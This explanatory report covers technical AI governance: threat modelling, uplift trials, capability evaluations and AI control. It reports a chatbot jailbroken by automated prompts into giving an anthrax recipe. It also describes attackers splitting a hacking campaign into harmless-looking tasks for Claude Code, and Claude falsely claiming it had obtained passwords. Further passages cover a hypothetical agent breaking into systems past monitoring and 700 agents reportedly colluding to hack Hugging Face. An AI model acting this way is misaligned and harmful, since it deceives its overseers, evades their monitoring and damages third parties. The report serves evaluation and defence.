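# Technical AI governance work: evaluations, threat assessment and control policy, and how machine-learning researchers move into it

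## What technical AI governance work is and who does it

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This definition comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a survey of the field by more than thirty researchers from universities, think tanks and companies. AI governance means the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work draws on computer science, engineering, mathematics or the physical sciences, while other governance work draws on law, economics or politics. For example, a lawyer might draft a rule that companies must test their AI models before release, and an engineer would do the technical part of governance by working out whether any existing test could establish what the rule requires.

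Reuel and colleagues describe three ways in which technical AI governance work helps. It can identify a need for action, as when someone who follows progress in video generation warns of convincing deepfakes before they become common. It can inform a choice, such as whether to make companies register their systems or disclose information about them. It can also create new options. For example, a reliable way to test a model through its ordinary user interface would let outside auditors check a company that does not share its code and data.

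The survey leaves out work that directly makes AI systems safer, except where that work also serves governance. In practice the distinction is small. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety research, and measuring for a government how often the refusals fail is technical governance, but both take much the same skills.

### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues organise the field in a table. The rows are capacities, the things that people who govern AI need to be able to do. The columns are targets, the parts of AI to which those capacities apply: data, compute (chips and data centres), models and algorithms, and deployment (real-world use). Each cell gives one open problem.

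| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding illegal or harmful training data | Telling AI training from other computing work | Reliable evaluations | Measuring effects on society |
| Access | Opening datasets to outsiders without breaching privacy | Providing computing power to outside researchers | Letting third parties examine a model | Access to user logs |
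| Verification | Confirming what data a model learned from | Confirming where a chip is | Confirming a model's claimed properties | Audits that others can check |
| Security | Stopping users from extracting training data | Tamper-resistant hardware | Preventing theft of a model | Detecting attacks on a model in use |

Two more capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, cut across all four targets.

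In assessment, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In spring 2026 it tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried that May. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours; the models were much quicker. Someone working on access might build a system that lets an auditor search a company's training data for copyrighted or illegal material without receiving a copy of it. In verification, an engineer might design a way for a chip to prove which country it is in, so that an export ban can still be enforced after the chip has left the factory. A security researcher might try to alter a freely downloadable model so that retraining it for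 malicious ends becomes too expensive to be worthwhile. Methods for this exist, but Reuel and colleagues regard their robustness as an open question.

Operationalisation means turning a goal into a requirement that someone can meet or break. If a law applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, somebody has to decide whether the computation spent on preparing the data counts. Ecosystem monitoring means following the field as a whole. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that the latest open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A government can use this lag as a rough estimate of how much time it gains when a company restricts access to a dangerous closed model.

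The capacities can conflict. Broad access to a system makes it harder to secure, and hardware that reports on the training of large models could also be used to spy on people with legitimate uses for the same chips. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that their six categories are complete or free of overlap. Their guide for readers lists problems for applied machine-learning researchers under every capacity except verification, where the listed problems suit theorists, cryptographers and hardware engineers.

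### The basic vocabulary

People who test AI models use the term *threat model* for a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm, how, and where AI changes the odds. For example, a threat model for biological weapons might describe a novice working alone who wants to make anthrax. The novice would have to find a method, buy equipment and get the procedure to work, and a chatbot could give the advice an expert otherwise would.

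An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what others can prevent it from doing. One example is a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, marked against experts' answers. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the model's best performance in such a test through prompts, tools or training. For example, a tester might let the model search the scientific literature and attempt each question ten times before recording a failure. Elicitation matters because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, a test of behaviour gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found how to bring it out.

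*Uplift* is how much AI improves an actor's success at a task. If 3 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary web search, and 6 of 20 similar novices complete it with web search and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability, such as "can give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen", at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

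A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a model less likely to be misused or to cause harm. For example, one chatbot refused when UK AISI's staff asked it for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The staff then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. Most safeguards against misuse are aimed at malicious users. *AI control* covers measures meant to prevent the AI system itself from causing serious harm, even if it does not share its developer's aims. An example is a separate program that reads every command an AI coding agent issues and holds back any that would send data out of the company.

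### Three kinds of post

Posts in the field differ mainly in what the holder has to deliver. Researchers produce findings or methods that others can use, such as a technique for recognising large training runs in a data centre without reading customers' data. People in operational technical posts deliver judgements about particular systems or events, in the form of pre-release test results, incident reports or audits. Advisers and rule-writers deliver briefings, standards or clauses. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Technical governance* describes a similar range, from jobs that are essentially research to jobs close to ordinary policy work, and its interviewees rate the ability to act as a "bridge" between research and policy among the most useful skills. One person may hold two kinds of post at once. In May 2026, Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of UK AISI and an adviser on AI to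 the Prime Minister.

In operational work, someone else sets the deadlines. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and UK AISI released its findings on it six days later. Testers in that position have to decide which experiments to drop and say what conclusions the remaining ones can support.

UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it has to negotiate with developers for permission to test their models. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, but its researchers still do not learn how companies train and build their leading models. Maintaining these arrangements is part of the job, and the institute's website lists a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its recent work.

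Much of the output is also confidential. The Indian Express describes an institute that publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. When the institute's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, breaks through a safeguard, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. That can change a product faster than a paper would, but researchers used to building a reputation on publications may still find the confidentiality a drawback.

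Operational jobs now extend beyond pre-release testing. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the UK's Budget of October 2026 set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This work presumably resembles forensics more than benchmark design.

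Advice depends on being understood by people who are not specialists. In 2025 Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Advice can also go to the top of government in writing. On 30 November 2026, UK AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) under the names of its two directors.

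The danger in drafting is that a technical misunderstanding becomes part of a rule or a classification. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which argues for bringing more technical researchers into governance, gives an example from aviation. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully grasp the risks of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 that was later implicated in two fatal crashes. They classed it as low-risk, and it escaped closer scrutiny. *Position* attributes this partly to the gap in expertise and partly to the regulator's lack of resources and pressure from industry. It adds that the organisations that write technical standards rely mostly on people from the industry in question. A researcher who joins a drafting committee should therefore expect to bargain with people whose employers will bear the cost of complying with the text.

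### Employers and the main public bodies

80,000 Hours sorts employers into governments, frontier AI companies, third-party auditors, think tanks and other nonprofits. The AI companies have internal teams for evaluations, information security and policy. Outside them, METR evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, and Epoch AI tracks and forecasts trends in AI development. People can also contribute part-time through universities and standards bodies. Pay and independence vary a good deal across these organisations.

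UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it studies the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, and works with developers and other governments to shape policy. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, so the larger figure must be a total over several years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026.

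Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. CAISI is a unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits a September 2026 executive order that, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

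CAISI's budget is still $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which roughly agrees with the £66 million above. The center's leadership has also been unstable. One director lost the job within days of his hiring in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director. In early November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House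 Science* (2026).

Job listings show more exactly how a testing body divides its work. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, all in London. Four invited expressions of interest in a research director post, the core technology team, the cyber and autonomous systems team, and technical roles in "agentic controls and forensics". The other four were specific jobs: an engineering lead for the team on human influence, a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, a leader for work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, and a research engineer or scientist for the alignment red team.

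The board lists cyber and chem-bio teams under "Risks" and alignment and the red team under "Solutions". At least two of the four specific jobs are for engineers, and none of the eight openings is a policy post. One day's vacancies are weak evidence about the existing staff, some of whom must advise ministers, but they do suggest that a public testing body hires software engineers as readily as researchers. The openings also cross the boundary that Reuel and colleagues draw, because the institute does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems safer, alongside its testing.

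### Whether policy still runs ahead of the technical means

The case for hiring such people rests largely on a 2024 position paper by Reuel and colleagues. They read AI laws and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and found that often nobody knew how to meet the technical demands in them. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but a 2023 review had found no safety evaluations for many kinds of risk. The Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, but no method existed for outsiders to check whether somebody was training such a model.

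The paper's second complaint was that governments had too few of the technical staff they need to set priorities, turn them into concrete requirements, and enforce them. The evidence for this is thinner. The authors concede that there is little data on how well prepared governments are, and their main statistic, that under 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government while over 65% went to the private sector, comes from a survey published in 2017. UK AISI has since recruited people who turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, which shows that a government can hire such staff when it tries.

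Later work still finds a gap, though the evidence is patchy. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025), a talk by a co-author of the position paper, again contrasts policy aspirations with technical reality. Its example is watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-generated content, which policymakers promoted while it was uncertain how well it would work. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that technical skills remained scarce in governance, but it is not a neutral source because its purpose is to steer people into careers of this kind.

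The most systematic recent check, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), covers a single field. It screened 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026 for work on evaluating AI in foreign-policy tasks such as negotiation, sanctions and crisis response, and found 12 relevant papers. These dealt overwhelmingly with assessment rather than the other capacities on the grid. The true amount of work is probably larger, because the screen relied mostly on titles and abstracts and governments have good reason to keep their own tests of diplomatic or military systems secret. But outsiders cannot check any secret work, and foreign ministries and armed forces are already trying out these systems.

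## Assessing threats: from a general worry to a claim that can be tested

"AI could help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who that person is, what they would have to do, or how well they would manage without AI. Threat assessment adds these details to turn the worry into a claim that evidence could support or undermine, such as "access to a chatbot doubles the share of untrained people who can do the laboratory work".

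In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this, adapted from fields such as nuclear power and finance. They object that AI companies set limits on what a model can do without working out how much harm would follow. The procedure below largely follows theirs.

### The procedure

**A testable claim names the actor and the harm.** An untrained person working alone and a state laboratory need separate threat models, because AI could help them at different points. The harm needs a unit of measurement and preferably a date. Murray and colleagues measure the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

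**Analysts can break the route to harm into steps.** In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra broadly outlines a biological attack, in which the attacker must obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Getting information from a chatbot is a small part of that. Analysts can work forwards from the first event, which gives an event tree, or backwards from the harm, which gives a fault tree.

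A threat assessment needs to identify **the step where AI could matter most**, usually one where people without AI tend to fail and AI could plausibly help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack in which the intruder has to move through large codebases and would very probably get stuck without a language model. If nine in ten people already manage a step without AI, even perfect advice can raise the success rate by only ten percentage points.

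**A threat assessment needs a baseline without AI.** An alarming chatbot answer may contain nothing a search engine would not have found. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, bases its baseline on intelligence about attackers, past cases and expert review. There have been so few biological attacks that the historical record can set an upper limit on the baseline but cannot determine its value.

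**Domain experts can estimate the probabilities.** In the Delphi process, a common method, experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals. The cyber study ran this process for one scenario, with nine security experts. For the others, it experimented with language models as estimators and had one expert look for implausible answers, which is a weak check.

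**The team needs to write down what would change its estimate before the evidence arrives.** For example, it might commit to doubling its estimate of the risk if 25% of novices with AI complete a set of laboratory tasks and only 5% of those without AI do.

### The basic formula

The steps feed into a short calculation:

> added expected harm = attempts × (success probability with AI − success probability without AI) × harm per success

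Suppose criminals make ten attempts a year at a certain kind of fraud, AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and each success costs the victims $200 million. The added expected harm is 10 × 0.005 × $200 million, or $10 million a year. (These numbers are invented.)

*Attempts* is the number of people who would try, multiplied by how often each of them tries. Police records, incident databases and AI companies' account data can all help estimate it. There are many cases of cybercrime to study but very few of bioterrorism. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says bioterrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom also have the biological expertise.

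The *difference in success probability* is the uplift, which is best measured by an experiment in which some people get AI and others do not. *Harm per success* is estimated from past events where there are any. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, which killed 13 people and injured thousands. Nobody has a comparable record for a deliberate pandemic, so analysts have to rely on models of disease spread and on natural outbreaks.

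The formula assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. AI might also change the number of attempts, and Guerra asks whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm. If AI doubled the number of attempts and changed nothing else, the formula would give an added harm of zero, even though the expected harm had doubled. In such cases, the analyst should multiply all three terms with AI and without it, then subtract the second product from the first.

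### A laboratory trial of uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease.

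Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group. After that, nobody taught them any technique beyond laboratory safety, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

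The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift, but it is only weak evidence against it, because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

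The AI group seemed to make more partial progress, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main measure, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

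### Why the estimate does not multiply

The uncertainty in a figure for one task compounds when the figure is extended to a whole attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has five steps and that AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely. Success over the whole attack is then 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4, times as likely. If the uplift is the same at every step but could lie anywhere in the interval, the multiplier for the whole attack ranges from 0.74<sup>5</sup> to 2.62<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2 to 123. At the low end, AI would cause about four in five otherwise successful attacks to fail.

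The figure of 5.4 is not a forecast. The width of the range depends heavily on assuming that all five steps share one uplift. If the uplift varied independently from step to step, the high and low values would partly cancel and the range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 21.5. Multiplication also ignores the fact that a success rate cannot exceed 100%. For example, 55% of the novices grew cells without AI, and multiplying that rate by 2.62 gives 144%.

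The trial's own results do not fit this calculation either. Three steps at 1.4 each would give a ratio of 2.7 for the core sequence, but Hong and colleagues estimated 1.32 with their model, and the raw counts gave a ratio below 1. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI may help with those much more or much less. A ratio also means little without a baseline. If a lone novice's chance of completing the whole route is one in a million, multiplying it by 5.4 raises it only to about one in 185,000.

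### Other uplift studies

Novices gain far more from AI when they work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments spent up to 13 hours on test problems, and those with AI outscored experts on several tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human studies published since 2023, puts the gain in accuracy at 4.16 times. It also includes a controlled trial of Claude Opus 4, with a ratio of 2.53, and several earlier studies that found no significant uplift, including a laboratory trial with eight people.

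People often fail to make full use of a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a virology troubleshooting test: 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own. Testing the model alone therefore overstates what a novice can do with it today, though a trial with novices may understate what they will do with more practice.

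As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. A co-author of the 2025 trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running (METR, 2026). The co-author attributes the slow pace more to a shortage of people who can run such studies than to a shortage of money, and proposes a trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

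### How well the experts predicted the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
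|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were furthest from the result, though with only 17 of them in the sample the ranking is uncertain. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

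Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of the large outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results, and nearly half of those who answered again did not change their estimate. This is reasonable, since a trial with novices tests only one part of the route, and the question also covered accidental leaks from laboratories. The forecasters said in advance that their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They thought such a result unlikely, and expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

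### Loss of control

The same procedure can be used when the worry is that an AI system will act against its developer's wishes. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover this case, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. The example here is therefore illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

The actor is an AI coding agent that a company uses internally, and the harm is that it breaks into another organisation's computers. For this, the agent must have access that makes a break-in possible and attempt one without authorisation, the automated monitoring must miss the attempt, and staff must fail to step in. Suppose the company runs 100,000 sessions a month and the agent makes such an attempt in one session out of 10,000, or ten times a month. If the monitoring and staff together miss 5% of these attempts, the company should expect a break-in about every two months.

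Human engineers break rules too, so one option for the comparison without AI is staff doing the same work with the same access. A company considering an upgrade would do better to compare the new model with its current one. In both cases the number of attempts changes along with the chance of success, so the analyst needs the full calculation instead of the short formula.

The most uncertain number is how often the agent attempts a break-in. Security specialists know a good deal about whether monitoring would catch one, but nobody has a long record of predicting what a new model will try. Logs from real use help, and so do tests if the system behaves the same way in them as it does at work. If attempts appear in one of every 1,000 logged sessions, the expected number of break-ins rises tenfold.

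The arithmetic in the invented example treats every session as a separate event with its own small chance of success. Agents that share what they learn break that assumption, because once one of them has found a way past the monitoring, the others can use it. A real case exposed this weakness in July 2026, when OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A headline in The Irish Times mentioned an unsanctioned message board and put the number of agents that worked together on the hack at 700.

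### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is the study of actual attackers and their methods. AI companies can do it because they have records of what people asked their models to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company labelled GTG-1002. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

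The analysts could see that the operators had told the model they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and had divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. At the peak the accounts issued several operations per second, too fast for a person at a keyboard. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that it was sifting stolen files and that nobody was asking it for explanations. Anthropic estimated from such patterns that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. The analysts also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

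Account data can link many sessions to one operator more easily than it can link an operator to a government. Anthropic states that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report includes no evidence for this. The report also omits the victims' names and the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The organisations Anthropic notified and the authorities it worked with may be able to check parts of the account, but other readers have to take it on trust, including the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic also believes attackers use other companies' models in much the same way, though it can see only how its own are used.

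A report like this helps estimate the number of attempts in the formula. It gives a minimum, since it omits attackers who escaped detection, and it identifies the steps for which attackers want AI. It does not give the uplift, because there is no comparison group. GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied mainly on standard open-source hacking tools, so it might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude. If AI did most of the work, though, the same people could attack more targets at once.

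Such reports have become broader. A public malware catalogue lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Outside researchers can sometimes see what no single company can. According to The Irish Times, a July 2026 University of Cambridge study found that Boko Haram militants had used tools from five AI developers for weapons engineering as well as propaganda.

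### How assessments go wrong

The most basic error is to pick the wrong bottleneck. After the 2025 trial, some people concluded that novices had failed for lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 had combined the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and the models had often given bad advice on it.

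A success rate of 12 in 29 may overstate the novices' ability, since those who got that far were perhaps the more able ones. But the reanalysis still changes what to expect next, because better advice will help if the obstacle is bad advice, but not much if it is clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find greater uplift. Their colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) at SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI's abilities in biology, had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a barrier. They point out that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

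Experts may also share a wrong assumption. Most of the 77 forecasters erred in the same direction, so a larger panel of similar people would not have helped much. Discussion can make this worse. The forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together after participants had seen both the trial's result and each other's answers, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from the evidence. As a precaution, organizers can recruit from several fields, keep everyone's first answers, and include some questions whose answers will soon be known, so that they can score the experts' accuracy.

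Secrecy makes errors of both kinds harder to find. A complete threat model for a biological weapon would be useful to an attacker, so there is good reason to withhold it, but then few people can check it for mistakes. Hong and colleagues dealt with this by having an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks before authorising publication. The reanalysis went further, because people outside the original team could read the transcripts and notebooks. Nobody would have found the error about DNA assembly from the published success rates alone.

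### Are the numbers just guesswork?

Critics can fairly object that many of the inputs are opinions, and that multiplying them produces false precision. Murray and colleagues reply that the usual alternative is worse. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is too vague to be proved wrong, whereas a prediction that it will increase the damage tenfold is wrong if yearly losses stay the same. Estimating each term separately also makes it clear where people disagree. One expert may fear AI-assisted bioterrorism because they expect many people to attempt it, and another because they think AI can teach laboratory skills. A trial like Hong and colleagues' should change only the second expert's estimate.

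AI risk estimates have less data behind them than the power plant estimates of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supporters also cite as a precedent for using expert judgement. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. On the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A regulator could not safely use the median of such widely spread estimates to set a maximum acceptable risk. The estimates are more useful for deciding what to test, because that requires only a rough idea of which uncertain step affects the total most. After the reanalysis, for example, a team that can run only one new experiment might reasonably test whether novices using current models now get correct advice on DNA assembly.

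## Designing and running a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when somebody directs it to try. One of the best-documented examples is UK AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

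This looks like a doubling in a month. Whether it is one depends on choices the testers made about tasks, budgets, runs and scoring.

### The question

Whether a model could help hackers is too broad a question for a single test. The Last Ones tests only whether a model can take over a small, poorly defended company network without human help, when someone tells it to and it already has access. Each of these conditions limits what the result means. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems of this kind, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

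It also helps to write down what the test will leave out. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR (2026) stated that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or how well the model's behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions. Without that statement, a reader might take a reassuring answer about research speed as evidence that the model was safe in general.

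### Choosing the tasks

Testers can use many short tasks or a few long ones, and UK AISI uses both. Its short tasks include capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These are easy to mark, and a suite of 71 gives many data points. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. A model might manage every step separately but lose track of the plan when carrying them out in sequence.

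Simulated networks like The Last Ones, which testers call cyber ranges, cover the whole attack chain. Building them takes experts, and in May 2026 UK AISI had only two. With so few, a quirk in one range's design can determine the result. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

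A task is uninformative if every model solves it or none can. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks in UK AISI's suite of short exercises on every attempt, so these tasks could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. UK AISI is building new ranges with active defences, partly for this reason.

Designers also tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out work that depends on judgement. METR tried to correct this in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology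 Review. Human marking is slower, and two markers may disagree, but a suite without human-marked tasks would have missed this weakness.

### Human baselines

A human baseline records how well, or how quickly, people do the same task. It lets evaluators express a result such as "the model finished 32 steps" as the amount of skilled work the model can replace. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes 20 hours of expert work.

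Evaluators can measure a task's difficulty by timing people on it instead of asking experts to estimate how long it would take. UK AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks in its suite of short exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Timing is more objective but expensive, since timing ten people on a 20-hour attack takes 200 hours of specialist labour. An estimate costs almost nothing, but could be too high or too low. This problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models and have the fewest timed baselines.

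Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and an error in the estimate of expert time would not change that. But if the attack takes an expert 40 hours rather than the estimated 20, each success replaced twice as much labour.

### Access terms

An outside evaluator has to agree with the developer on which version of the model to test and which safeguards to switch off. UK AISI runs its cyber tests with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. These filters block dangerous requests, so leaving them on would make it hard to tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a filter stopped it. But the filters should stay on if the evaluation is meant to measure what an ordinary customer could do with the product.

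Access to a model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, also matters because it can reveal that the model reached the right answer by cheating or suspected it was being tested. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought as well as the final version of the model and a "railfree" version.

Testers often have little time to evaluate a model. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. A tester with so little time has to choose between trying more kinds of task and repeating each one often enough to trust the result.

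The terms also determine what the evaluator can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for the text. METR says that OpenAI reviewed the text for confidential information and that the review did not change METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final version.

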